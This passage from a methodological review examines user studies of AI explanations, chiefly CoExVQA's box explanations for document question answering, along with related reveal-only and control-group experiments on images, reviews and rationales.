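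More participants would barely have helped. As their number grows, the effective number of replies approaches the number of documents divided by $r$, which is about 13 for right predictions and 7 for wrong ones, and the 17 participants had already come close to those limits. Giving each participant a different set of six pages would have helped a great deal, because the same 102 replies would then have covered 102 documents.

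A simpler check treats each document as a single observation. There are 15 ways to choose two documents out of six, so the two with wrong predictions would have the lowest recovery rates by chance one time in 15. Even this most extreme ranking would miss the usual standard of one in 20.

A claim about CoExVQA's explanations extends to documents that nobody in the study saw. The six pages are therefore a sample, just as the 17 people are, and the analysis has to allow for variation in both. Herbert Clark raised this problem in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), which pointed out that experimenters who tested a few words often drew conclusions about language in general, while their statistics allowed only for differences between people. Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny made the same case for social psychology in *Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology*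 (2012).

The direction of the gap is hardly in doubt, because the coverage figures from thousands of questions predict it. Its size is uncertain, because the true recovery rate on wrong predictions could plausibly be 5% or 50%, which would imply very different explanations.

### The recovery rate across all questions

The study contained two right predictions for every wrong one, a better record than CoExVQA has on either of its datasets. If the two recovery rates carried over to other pages, the overall rate would depend on the model's accuracy $a$:

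$$R = 0.88\,a + 0.15\,(1-a).$$

This gives 0.40 on DocVQA, where CoExVQA's accuracy is 0.34, and 0.60 on the invoices of PFL-DocVQA, where its accuracy is 0.61. People who read DocVQA's plain pages have an accuracy more than twice the 0.40 figure.

The formula also shows that recovering an answer from the explanation beats accepting the model's own only when the model's accuracy is below about 0.56. Below that threshold, people correct more of the model's errors than they lose of its right answers. On invoices, they would do slightly better to accept the model's answers. The threshold depends heavily on the 15%, which comes from two pages. Indrehus and colleagues could also fairly object that nobody would use the system with its answers hidden, but that objection applies equally to using the 88% as evidence that the explanations are useful in practice.

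### How well current models locate their answers

The best current models answer DocVQA questions almost as well as people do. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the formula gives an overall recovery rate of 0.84. Someone who worked from its explanations instead of accepting its answers would be wrong about three times as often.

General-purpose models are much worse at locating their answers. In *Towards Reliable and Interpretable Document Question Answering via VLMs*, Chen, Giovannini and colleagues (2025) asked models for an answer and its coordinates on the page. They measured the overlap between the predicted and true boxes as their shared area divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4 had an ANLS of 0.737 and a mean overlap of 0.031. In *ExStrucTiny* (2026), a test of extracting information from document images, the best overlap was 0.144.

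*RAPTOR+* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 read cancer referral documents accurately and drew boxes for 81.9% of the fields, but almost all of the boxes were in the wrong place. A clinician who used them to check an answer would usually be looking at unrelated text.

*CiteVQA* gives credit only when a model gets the answer right and also cites the right part of the document, such as a paragraph or table. The table compares that score with the score for answers alone. The two scores use different marking schemes, so the gaps between them are approximate.

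| Model | Answer alone | Answer and location |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |

Three of these models answer almost equally well, yet their combined scores range from 17.5 to 76.0. Ma and colleagues published these results in May 2026, and newer models may do better. A few months later, *DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) still found weak performance among 16 models without special training. Those with more than 30 billion parameters rarely scored above 35% for location. *DocVAL*, by contrast, describes large models' ability to locate answers as strong and attributes the weakness to compact models.

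Part of the trouble is that there's often no single correct box. In *ViDoRe V3* (2026), the boxes that different people drew around the evidence on the same page had a mean overlap of only about 0.50. But the two models compared with them, including Gemini 3 Pro, scored well below the human level even on pages where people mostly agreed.

Models also struggle to express a location as numbers. Chen and colleagues took the answer from a Qwen model, searched for it in the page's text and drew the box around the match, which raised the overlap from about 0.05 to 0.49. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) obtained a similar improvement across six open models by having them quote their evidence word for word and using software to find the quotation. Such a box shows where the text occurs, which is useful for checking, but it doesn't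 show that the model read the answer there. The software also matches an invented quotation to some plausible region instead of flagging it.

Training can also help. In *Look as You Think*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for citing a region at each step of its reasoning. On questions about single Wikipedia pages, the share of cited boxes with an overlap above one half with the correct region rose from 0.8% to 57.8%, and answer accuracy rose from 69.4% to 73.1%.

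These results weaken the selection argument for models that can read the whole page, because such models can answer correctly even when their boxes are badly placed. If people could see only the regions that Claude Sonnet 4 boxed, they would probably fail on most of the questions it had answered correctly. Their low recovery rate would reveal the badly placed boxes, which the accuracy figures don't show. An explanation-only test is therefore more informative for such models than for CoExVQA, whose design already ensures that right answers come from inside the box.

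### Answers that need more than one box

CoExVQA draws a single rectangle. This suits DocVQA, where the question writers copied each answer from the page, but many questions have answers that the page doesn't state. Liu and colleagues give the example of asking how many patients took part in a study reported in a medical paper. A reader has to find the table that lists 204 men and 27 women, understand that *n* means the number of patients, and add the two figures to get 231.

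The two figures in that table are next to each other, so one box can hold both. If they were at the top and bottom of a page, a box around both would cover nearly everything in between, and if they were on separate pages, no box could hold both. CoExVQA's heatmap could mark two distant places, but the model reads its answer only from the box, so it would still miss one of them.

Such questions are common outside DocVQA. De Grandis and colleagues note that 25.5% of the questions in SlideVQA, a dataset about presentation slides, involve arithmetic. Questions in *CiteVQA* need 2.57 pieces of evidence on average and as many as ten. Llabrés, Serra Ortega and colleagues (2026) report in *ICDAR2026 Competition on Multimodal Reasoning over Documents in Multiple Domains* that the strongest entries combined several components to extract, retrieve and verify evidence.

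Tests of how well models locate answers often leave out questions that require a calculation. Chen and colleagues used only questions whose answers fit in one box, and De Grandis and colleagues discarded examples with several evidence boxes. But these questions are useful in an explanation-only test, because someone who copies 204 or 27 out of a box still has the wrong answer. A correct reply of 231 would show that the person had understood how the figures fit together.

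## Experiments in which only the highlighted part can be seen

CoExVQA's participants saw the whole page, so a correct answer could have come from the red box, the text around it or both. A reveal-only test hides everything outside the highlighted part, so a correct answer must come from that part or from a guess. Researchers have tested people this way with photographs and film reviews. For documents, the nearest equivalent is a 2025 study in which people rated masked pages but did not have to answer questions from them.

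### A guessing game becomes a test

The design comes from an online game that von Ahn, Liu and Blum described in *Peekaboom* (2006). They designed it to collect training data for computer vision, which then needed people to mark where objects were in pictures. The game pairs two strangers. One of them, Boom, sees a picture and a related word, such as "cow". The other, Peek, starts with a blank screen. Each time Boom clicks on the picture, Peek sees the part within 20 pixels of the click, and Peek types guesses until one is right. Both players earn the same points and then swap roles. A session lasts four minutes, so Boom does best by uncovering only what Peek needs.

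In the first month, 14,153 people played and completed 1,122,998 successful rounds. Von Ahn and colleagues call the uncovered area the "pixels necessary to guess the word", but a successful round shows only that the area was enough for that particular Peek. Boom may have uncovered more than Peek needed. Boom could also help in other ways, such as telling Peek whether a guess was hot or cold. If the picture showed an elephant and the word was "trunk", the uncovered area would also fit "elephant", "tusk" and "ear", so Boom could send a ripple across Peek's screen to point at the right spot. Questions about documents mostly avoid this ambiguity because they state what to look for.

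In 2021, Lu and colleagues replaced Boom with a saliency map. They took 300 photographs of food and 950 of animals, and used four methods to rank each photograph's pixels by how much they mattered to an image classifier. A fifth ranking was random. About 3,200 crowd workers then played Peek, choosing from a short list of labels. They started with the top 5% of pixels and saw more after each wrong answer or "I don't know". Ten workers judged each combination of photograph and ranking.

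The researchers plotted the share of correct answers against the share of pixels on view and measured the area under the curve. If $a_i$ is the accuracy when a share $r_i$ of the pixels is visible, with $r_i$ rising from 0 to 1, the area is

$$\sum_{i=2}^{n} \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_i - r_{i-1})(a_i + a_{i-1}).$$

This area is the average accuracy over all levels of exposure, so a map that let everyone answer correctly from the first few pixels would score close to 1. The table gives the areas for people and for a classifier given the same kind of partly hidden pictures.

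| Order of pixels | Food: people | Animals: people | Food: classifier | Animals: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.639 | 0.752 | 0.669 | 0.619 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.469 | 0.696 | 0.340 | 0.311 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.425 | 0.592 | 0.265 | 0.294 |
| Plain gradient | 0.396 | 0.608 | 0.316 | 0.354 |
| Random | 0.334 | 0.354 | 0.136 | 0.137 |

The random order shows how much of each score comes from the people rather than the map. People can often recognise an animal from scattered dots once enough are visible. They can also guess from the list and rule out labels that turn out to be wrong. Both help whatever order the pixels appear in. On food, SmoothGrad scored 0.425 and random pixels scored 0.334, so the map added only 0.09. Grad-CAM added 0.31 on food and 0.40 on animals. The CoExVQA study had no random box to compare with, so the same subtraction can't be done for its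 88%.

Random dots are a fairly weak baseline for Grad-CAM, though. Grad-CAM computes its map on a grid as coarse as 7 by 7 squares and stretches it over the picture, so its top pixels mostly form solid patches, while random pixels are scattered. Lu and colleagues think this is probably why Grad-CAM did best. If so, part of its lead comes from the shape of what it reveals, and a solid patch in a random place might also have beaten the dots.

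### Can a machine stand in for the people?

Crowd workers cost money, so researchers usually score saliency maps automatically. Lu and colleagues tried four such scores. Two of them remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how much the classifier's performance drops, and the other two keep those pixels and remove the rest. In each pair, one version trains a new classifier on the altered pictures and the other does not.

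None of the four scores ranked the methods in the same order as the crowd did. The worst mismatch came from removing the top pixels without retraining. On food, this score put Grad-CAM last, behind random pixels, although people found it the most helpful by a wide margin. The score in the table, which keeps the top pixels and does not retrain, came closest. It is the same test with a classifier in the role of Peek, and on each set of pictures its order differs from the crowd's only by swapping two neighbours. That is decent agreement, given that there are only five methods to rank and that SmoothGrad and the plain gradient were nearly tied among people. The classifier is still not a substitute for people, because the gaps between methods are quite different in size for the two. On animals, guided backpropagation was almost as good as Grad-CAM for people, but only half as good for the classifier.

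The researchers also checked whether they needed ten workers per combination. With only one, the methods ranked in the same order on both sets of pictures. The result is based on 1,250 different pictures, so having more workers judge each one adds little.

### The same method can help with one picture and fail with another

Grad-CAM did best on both food and animals, but in all those pictures one thing fills much of the frame. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023) used a wider range of pictures, with 60 photographs in three groups: lighthouses and windmills, offices and dining rooms, and deserts and wheat fields. They blacked out all but 5% of each picture, choosing that 5% in four different ways.

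Two of the four ways of choosing the highlighted part used people. In an earlier experiment, 25 participants classified the full pictures while a camera tracked their gaze, and also outlined the part they considered most relevant. The other two ways used a classifier, a ResNet-152, explained by either Grad-CAM or XRAI, a method that first divides the picture into regions with clear edges. Both methods produce connected patches, so scattered dots cannot explain differences between them.

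Participants saw a word such as "desert" for one second, then a fragment, and pressed one key if the two matched and another if they did not. In the first experiment, with 24 participants, a mismatched word could come from any of the other groups. The researchers realised that this made mismatches too easy, because someone who saw a dark square could rule out a desert without recognising the square as a computer monitor. In the second experiment, with 24 new participants, the mismatched word was always the closest wrong one, so a fragment of a lighthouse might follow the word "windmill". The table shows how often they pressed the wrong key and, in brackets, how long they took in milliseconds.

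| Picture | Human gaze | Human drawing | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse or windmill | 4.0% (900) | 4.2% (828) | 15.0% (1,059) | 7.5% (947) |
| Office or dining room | 6.2% (1,026) | 9.0% (995) | 6.0% (976) | 16.2% (1,292) |
| Desert or wheat field | 12.9% (1,014) | 10.4% (947) | 15.0% (1,002) | 19.4% (1,088) |

With lighthouses and windmills, people made twice as many errors from Grad-CAM's fragments as from XRAI's. With rooms, they made nearly three times as many errors from XRAI's fragments as from Grad-CAM's. What the fragments showed may explain the difference. Grad-CAM often revealed the bottom of a lighthouse and some of its surroundings but left the distinctive top hidden. In rooms, XRAI picked out things with sharp edges, such as the seat of a chair or a blank screen, which could belong almost anywhere, while Grad-CAM was more likely to reveal the dishes on a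 dining table.

A single recovery rate for an explanation method would average over such reversals. They probably occur with documents too. A small box suits a date that stands alone on a letter, but a figure in a large table means little without its row and column headings. The six pages in the CoExVQA study are too few to look for such differences.

In the first experiment, people's error rate was 11.9% with Grad-CAM's highlights of lighthouses and windmills and 9.2% with XRAI's, a difference that could have been chance. The difference became clear only in the second experiment, where the wrong word was a close rival to the right one. This matters for test design because how much a fragment has to contain depends on what the reader must rule out. For example, a page with one date on it is a much easier test than a page with five.

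### Enough for whom?

Müller and colleagues gave the same fragments to the classifier that Grad-CAM and XRAI were explaining, and counted a success when the right category was among its top five guesses. For lighthouses and windmills, the classifier succeeded with 80% of the fragments that people had drawn, 50% of XRAI's, 35% of those based on gaze and 30% of Grad-CAM's. For offices and dining rooms, it always failed with all four kinds of fragment.

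People had identified most of those same rooms correctly. The comparison is not quite fair, because people only had to accept or reject one word, while the classifier had to choose among 365 categories and had been trained on complete pictures. But these disadvantages applied equally to all four kinds of fragment, so they don't explain why the classifier did much worse with gaze than with drawings, when people did about equally well with both. The gaze fragments were often separate blobs, and Müller and colleagues suspect that this made them harder for the classifier to categorize, while people ignored the breaks and attended to the content.

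A fragment that is enough for a person may not be enough for a model, or the reverse. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes two experiments whose results depended on who chose the fragments. In the earlier one, from 2016, Ullman and colleagues cropped or blurred pictures step by step until more than half of their participants could no longer name the object. At the last step, recognition by people fell by 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, while recognition by computer vision algorithms fell by only 0.14. The researchers took this as a sign that people use features that the algorithms lack.

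In 2019, Srivastava and colleagues used a machine to search for the smallest recognisable crops instead. On those crops, the neural network had a fairly large drop in recognition and people had a small one. The sudden collapse came at least partly from how the crops were selected, since each search had looked for the point where one kind of reader, human or machine, fails.

### People are not always good at choosing the evidence

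Müller and colleagues found, roughly, that fragments chosen by other people help human readers most, but the result of an earlier experiment fits this less well. In *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2019) divided 300 photographs into 50 segments each and asked crowd workers to click on the segments that identified the object, most important first. The researchers also ranked the segments by their importance to each of three image classifiers. Other workers then uncovered the pictures one segment at a time, in one of these four orders, and typed guesses. Whoever needed the fewest segments received a small bonus.

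Within the first five segments, workers recognised 62 pictures when the order came from a classifier called Inception-ResNet, and 33 when it came from people. The other two classifiers did worse than people, with 21 pictures for Inception and 16 for VGG, so machines do not always choose better evidence than people do.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people leave out context they rely on. For a picture of women in kimonos, the workers chose pieces of the cloth, while the classifiers also picked out faces and hands. Patterned cloth could be a curtain, but it is probably clothing if there is a face above it. The workers mostly chose only the object, even though the instructions explicitly encouraged them to include such clues.

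Müller and colleagues object that the task pushed people in this direction, because anyone who has to click on the most relevant pieces of a kimono will click on the kimono, whether or not they would look only there when trying to recognise one. In their own study, people's gaze and drawings both covered plenty of the surroundings, and human choices did at least as well as the classifier's in nearly every case. Their account seems the better explanation of the conflict, though the two experiments also used different pictures and tasks.

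Zhang and colleagues also measured how closely each classifier's ranking agreed with the human one. On pictures of easily identified objects, the agreement for the top five segments was 0.89 for Inception and 0.87 for Inception-ResNet. Although these scores were nearly equal, people recognised three times as many pictures from one classifier's highlights as from the other's. Agreement with human highlights, which many papers report as evidence that people will find an explanation useful, would have been a poor guide here.

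### Answering questions from a blurred picture

Recognising an object is simpler than answering a question about a scene, where the relevant part changes with the question. The experiment in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) is closer to answering questions about documents. Participants saw a blurred photograph with a question and rubbed the mouse over the regions they wanted to sharpen. A second group then answered the questions from the partly sharpened pictures. If the first group had sharpened too little, the second group would get the answers wrong.

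The researchers tried three versions of the first task, which differed in how much the person doing the sharpening knew.

| What the sharpener saw | Accuracy of the second group |
|---|---|
| Blurred picture and question | 75.2% |
| Blurred picture, question and correct answer | 78.7% |
| Blurred picture, original picture, question and correct answer | 71.2% |
| No sharpening: the second group saw the original picture | 80.0% |

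In the first version, counting questions often failed. A participant asked how many players are visible might sharpen an area with two players, answer "two" and never find the third elsewhere in the picture. Questions of the form "Is there a ...?" failed in the same way. In both cases, participants could not know when to stop sharpening. Giving them the correct answer solved this, because someone who knows there are three players keeps looking until all three have appeared.

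An explanation that consists of one box would have the same problem. To confirm that a contract has exactly three signatures, or none, a reader has to know that there are no signatures outside the box, which the box cannot show while the rest of the document is hidden.

Participants in the third version had the most information but produced the worst pictures. They could see the original photograph and the answer, and had to imagine someone who could see neither. Das and colleagues call this task counterintuitive. The result suggests that someone who already knows the answer is a poor judge of what another person needs to find it, which is a problem for any study that asks people to rate an explanation while showing them the answer.

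With the best version, the second group came within 1.3 percentage points of the accuracy they reached with the original picture. This doesn't establish that the sharpened regions are enough on their own, because the blur hid only part of the rest. A tennis court, for example, is still recognizable in a blurred photograph. Das and colleagues did not report how well people answer from the fully blurred picture, so how much the sharpened regions helped is unknown. The regions may have added little for many questions, since people can guess a good share of such answers without any picture. Blurring hides much more of a page of small print, so the design would suit documents better than photographs.

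The researchers then compared the regions people had sharpened with the attention maps of question-answering models. The most accurate model's maps had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the human maps, while two people's maps for the same question had a correlation of 0.62. The researchers did not test whether people could answer from pictures sharpened according to the models' maps. Zhang and colleagues' result with the two equally human-looking classifiers makes it hard to guess how well people would have done.

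### Rating a masked page instead of answering from it

In 2025, Souibgui and colleagues came close to running a reveal-only test on documents. To evaluate DocVXQA, the system whose masks CoExVQA builds on, they showed 42 people ten document pages. Each page came with a question, the correct answer and four masked versions of the page, one from DocVXQA and three from other methods. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they could answer the question using only the masked image. They also rated how clearly the mask presented the necessary information.

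| Method | Confidence in answering | Clarity | Share of page visible across DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVXQA | 4.49 | 3.56 | 23% |
| ColPali with Pix2Struct | 3.97 | 3.02 | 23% |
| Raw attention, lower threshold | 2.90 | 2.75 | 8% |
| Raw attention, higher threshold | 2.26 | 2.34 | 4% |

Participants in the study by Souibgui and colleagues already had the answer to each question and estimated whether they could have found it, rather than answering the question themselves. The researchers nonetheless conclude that their explanations let people confidently answer questions without the original image.

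Recognizing a known answer is a very different task from finding it. In one of the paper's examples, the question is "What is the total amount?" and the answer is $180,000. If a mask leaves that figure visible but hides the word "total", a participant who knows the answer sees it there and may well feel confident. A participant who doesn't know it would have to decide whether $180,000 is the total, a subtotal or a deposit. If it is the only visible number, they would probably copy it anyway and be right by luck. The researchers noticed this in their own model, which will use any number a mask leaves visible "even without evidence that it corresponds" to the total.

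People may have felt less confident with the attention masks simply because those masks generally showed much less of the page. The comparison between DocVXQA and ColPali is fairer, since both leave about the same area visible. DocVXQA's lead of half a point over ColPali fits a second study, in which 12 people compared the two kinds of mask directly and preferred DocVXQA's in 163 of 252 trials. However, people may prefer a tidy mask even if it doesn't help them answer any better.

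Müller and colleagues also asked 32 of their participants to rate, with the correct label visible, how well each fragment showed what it was supposed to show. The ratings put Grad-CAM and XRAI in the same order as the errors did for every type of picture, including the reversal between objects and rooms. However, those raters had just spent some 20 minutes trying to identify the same fragments, so they had learned which ones were hard, while the DocVXQA raters had no such practice. Ratings may put methods in the right order, but they don't give a recovery rate. An average confidence of 4.49 out of 5 could go with a human recovery rate of 60% or 95%. On the full DocVQA test, the DocVXQA model answered only 38% of questions exactly right from its own masks, and it did no better or worse from ColPali's.

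To make this a proper test, the researchers would have needed to remove the answer and have people type their own. They would also have needed to show each person only one mask per page, because anyone who sees four versions of a page soon pieces together the whole page.

### Hiding most of a text

In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a model to decide whether a film review is positive or negative and select the words it relies on. The model could select from 10% to 50% of the text. Crowd workers saw only the selected words and guessed whether the full review was positive or negative. Strings of dots of random length replaced the other words, so the workers couldn't tell how much text was missing.

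The researchers used 100 reviews that the model had classified correctly, with ten versions of each. Five versions showed rationales of different lengths, and the other five showed randomly chosen stretches of text of the same lengths. The random text was also split into the same number of pieces as the rationales, which avoids the objection to Lu and colleagues' random dots. The researchers divided the 110 workers into groups so that nobody saw the same review twice.

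When workers saw only 10% of the text, they were right 61% of the time with the model's rationales and 63% with random words. Each figure comes from nearly 600 replies, and chance would often produce a gap of that size, so this doesn't show that the shortest rationales are worse than random words. But they were no better, and both scores are not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

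Longer rationales helped workers label the reviews correctly. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision (how often workers were right when they chose a label) and recall (the share of reviews with that label that they found).

| Share of text shown | Negative reviews: model's words | Negative reviews: random words | Positive reviews: model's words | Positive reviews: random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
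| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The model's words had their largest advantage at 40%, and beyond that point the gains levelled off. Many earlier systems selected between 10% and 30% of the text, on the assumption that readers prefer a short explanation. Shen and colleagues point out that a model might, for example, select "life-affirming" but leave out the "not" before it. The model may still classify the review correctly from other patterns it has learned, but a person who sees only "life-affirming" can't tell what the reviewer thought.

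CoExVQA's boxes cover under 3% of the page, far below the level at which rationales began to help in this experiment. The boxes may still be large enough, because a typical DocVQA answer is in one place, whereas a review's opinion is spread over many sentences.

### Explanations that a model writes

When the explanation is a written rationale instead of a highlight, readers see the whole question and the model's reasoning, and have to rely on those and on general knowledge. *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such reasoning helps. People first answered a question unaided, then read a rationale from one of three language models and answered again. Five people did this for each question, and the researchers used the majority's answer.

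A rationale counted as useful if people were wrong before reading it and right afterwards. If they were wrong afterwards, it counted as not useful. If they were right both times, its usefulness was unclear.

| | Yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) | Multiple-choice questions (OBQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 17.8% | 15.3% |
| Not useful | 35.0% | 54.9% |
| Unsure | 47.2% | 29.9% |

People were therefore right after reading the rationale on about 65% of the yes-or-no questions and 45% of the multiple-choice ones. It would be natural to conclude that rationales helped a little, but the figures don't settle even that. The "not useful" group combines people who were wrong all along with people who were right until they read the rationale. Suppose that a share $m$ of the yes-or-no questions belongs to this second, misled group. The net gain from the rationales is then

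$$17.8 - m$$

percentage points, and $m$ could be anything from 0 to 35. If rationales misled people on more than about half of the questions in the "not useful" group, they did more harm than good. Joshi and colleagues report that rationales often did mislead people, but the three categories don't show how often.

There was also no control group that answered twice without seeing a rationale. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who has second thoughts about a wrong answer will switch to the right one, whatever the rationale contains. The content can matter so little that one rationale counted as useful despite a false date. The question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. The model wrote that the Harlem Renaissance began in the late 1600s and that Capone was born in 1888. The movement began in the twentieth century, but the false date also leads to "yes",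 so people still reached the right answer.

Whether a rationale helped was almost unrelated to whether the model had answered correctly. The association was 0.04 for the yes-or-no questions and 0.02 for the multiple-choice ones, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means that one fully determines the other. With CoExVQA, recovery followed the model's accuracy closely because the model reads its answer from the box. Nothing ties a written rationale to the answer in this way, and the version of GPT-3 in this experiment even wrote its rationale after its answer. A T5 model was the most accurate of the three models on the yes-or-no questions, at 67%, but it also had the largest share of rationales that were not useful.

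Joshi and colleagues also tested whether a rationale helps people answer questions other than the one it was written for. They gave people a rationale for one question and then asked a related one, such as a version with the opposite answer or a different question that needs similar reasoning. Rationales that had been useful for the original question also improved people's answers to the new ones. People couldn't have copied these answers from the rationale, because it was not about the new question. The same test would work with documents. After seeing the box for the 1987 expenses, a person could answer a question about 1988 from the same table only if the explanation had shown them how the table works.

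### When the reader has the whole input

All of these models are old. VGG19 dates from 2014, and the GPT-3 and T5 models that Joshi and colleagues tested got about a third or more of the yes-or-no questions wrong. A current model would write better rationales, and we shouldn't expect Grad-CAM's strengths and weaknesses on dining rooms to carry over to a current model. The findings about people should hold for longer, because people looking at 5% of a photograph have much the same eyesight and knowledge as they did in 2006.

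If people in a reveal-only test do better than a comparison group shown random parts of the same size, the visible part was enough for them to answer, but this doesn't establish that they needed it. Das and colleagues point out that if a region is enough to answer a question, so is every larger region that contains it, including the whole picture. They add that asking for the smallest sufficient region doesn't really solve the problem, because people can still answer when random pixels are blacked out almost anywhere. Reports of recovery rates therefore need to include the size of the visible part.

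The test also cannot show that an explanation is useful to someone who has the entire input. Müller and colleagues acknowledge this. They had no group that saw the full pictures, because people obviously identify a complete photograph of a lighthouse more easily than 5% of one. They wanted to find out what information the fragments contain, and they describe the work as basic research, not as a trial of a tool.

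A test that shows only the highlighted part can also overstate or understate how useful the highlight is. Suppose the box highlighted for an answer about publication expenses contains only the figure 10,596. With the rest of the page hidden, everyone would copy the figure and the recovery rate would be 100%, although nobody could tell whether it belonged to publications or to travel. Now suppose the box contains the whole row of yearly figures but omits the year headings. Most people would fail with the rest of the page hidden, but if they could see it, the box would lead them to the right row and they could read the year from the top of the column.

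## Experiments that show the explanation, hide the prediction and compare with no help

A person who can see a whole page, face or review can often answer a question about it without an explanation. To measure what an explanation adds, researchers show one group the input with the explanation and a control group the input alone, and hide the model's prediction from both. Indrehus and colleagues had no such control group. Other teams have made this comparison on other tasks and often found small gains or none.

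### Guessing ages from faces

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked people to guess ages from photographs of faces. They randomly assigned 1,058 crowd workers to 13 conditions, about 83 to each, and each person made ten guesses. People working alone were off by 10.0 years on average, and the model, a neural network, by 8.5. People could do the task, but not well, so an explanation that conveyed what the model had learned could have helped them.

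Three conditions showed an explanation and hid the model's guess. In one, each photograph came with the model's heatmap, which mostly marked the skin around the eyes, then lines on the face and the areas around the mouth and nose. Another used heatmaps from a weaker model, which marked similar places more diffusely. In the third, the guide condition, participants saw a grid of sample heatmaps before starting and read which areas of a face mattered most. Each photograph then came with a reminder but no heatmap of its own.

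| What participants saw besides the face | Mean error in years | Estimated change from no help (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 | |
| Strong model's heatmap | 9.7 | −0.5 (−1.5 to 0.3) |
| Weak model's heatmap | 10.2 | 0.2 (−0.7 to 0.9) |
| Written guide to important areas | 9.4 | −1.2 (−2.0 to −0.4) |
| Model's guess | 8.4 | −1.8 (−2.6 to −1.1) |
| Model's guess and strong model's heatmap | 8.0 | −2.2 (−3.2 to −1.3) |

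The estimates in the last column allow for differences between people and between photographs, so they don't exactly match the differences in mean error.

Neither heatmap clearly helped when the model's guess was hidden. But Chu and colleagues designed the study to detect a difference of one year, so they could easily have missed a gain of half a year, and the interval for the strong model's heatmap includes gains of up to 1.5 years. The written guide did help, about two thirds as much as the model's guess. This is odd because the guide named the same areas that the heatmaps marked on each face. The intervals overlap a lot, so the difference between guide and heatmap may be chance. Words may also be easier to use than colours, since "lines anywhere on the face" describes what to look for as well as where.

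Hiding the model's guess may have been better than showing it in cases where the person had guessed better than average and the model worse. In these cases, people who saw the model's guess were 1.1 years further off than people without help, while the three groups that saw only an explanation did about as well as people without help. This comparison is rough because the researchers selected the cases partly by how well the participants had done.

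They also tested faulty heatmaps, but only alongside the model's guess. Some came from a model that had learned to use the brightness of the background, and others showed a random blob near the edge of the picture. Mean errors were 8.5 and 8.7 years, not significantly different from the 8.4 years when participants saw the guess alone. Participants still rated the random heatmaps 4.71 out of 7 for being understandable and reasonable, compared with 5.37 for the good ones. The experiment doesn't show how a faulty heatmap affects someone who can't see the model's guess.

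### Highlighted words in hotel reviews

People are much worse at spotting fake reviews than at guessing ages. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) used 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half genuine and half written by crowd workers who had only imagined a stay. The model was right 87% of the time. It gives every word a positive or negative weight and adds up the weights, so the words with the largest weights are a natural explanation.

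Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews. Some saw the ten most heavily weighted words in each review highlighted, either all in the same colour or in darker and lighter shades of blue. The researchers did not show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive", because that would have hinted at the model's prediction.

Without help, people were right 51.1% of the time, which is about chance. Both kinds of highlighting gave a small but statistically significant improvement. Showing the model's prediction instead raised accuracy to 61.9%, significantly higher than with the better kind of highlighting. Also telling people that the model was about 87% accurate raised their accuracy to 74.6%.

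The highlights helped a little, but Lai and Tan suspect they might not have helped at all without the three practice reviews that everyone saw first. One participant noticed that the deceptive practice review had "my" highlighted many times and looked for the same pattern afterwards.

A follow-up study, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020), tested whether people could use the highlights better after training. Participants first received guidelines and ten worked examples. People who invent a hotel stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention more specific places. Few readers would work this out from seeing "Chicago" in blue, so training might be necessary.

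After training, people without further help correctly judged whether a review was genuine or deceptive about 60% of the time. Highlighting words in a single colour made no detectable difference (p = 0.67). Accuracy rose to about 70% when the highlights were green for words typical of genuine reviews and red for words typical of deceptive ones. Also showing the model's prediction did not significantly improve accuracy beyond that.

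Both versions showed the same words, so the improvement must come from knowing which answer each word supported. But the colours also reveal the prediction. The model adds up word weights, so someone who sees that most of the ten heaviest words are red can be fairly sure that it predicted "deceptive". This would explain why also showing the prediction made so little difference. Participants may have inferred the model's answer from the colours without understanding why a word was suspicious.

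### When finding the right place is the hard part

To answer a question about a document, a person first has to find the relevant text. *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019) studied how highlighting affects crowd workers doing this kind of task. The workers decided, for example, whether a research abstract described a study of older adults or whether an Amazon review was about a book. Most people can answer such questions by reading the text. Some workers read plain text, and others saw passages highlighted by other workers or by algorithms. One algorithm was a question-answering model. The researchers highlighted the passage it selected and left the answer to the workers.

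Highlights made deciding easier but did not improve accuracy, and poor highlights could reduce it. This supports the suspicion that CoExVQA's misplaced boxes kept some participants from finding answers on pages they could read. Someone reading an abstract may skip everything outside the highlight, whereas people see a whole face at a glance, wherever a heatmap points.

Ramírez and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments. In one, highlighting relevant paragraphs in privacy policies made annotators faster but didn't change their accuracy. In the other, highlighting the target fields on forms made workers more accurate at digitising them. Of these experiments, copying a field from a form is probably the most similar to answering a DocVQA question from a red box.

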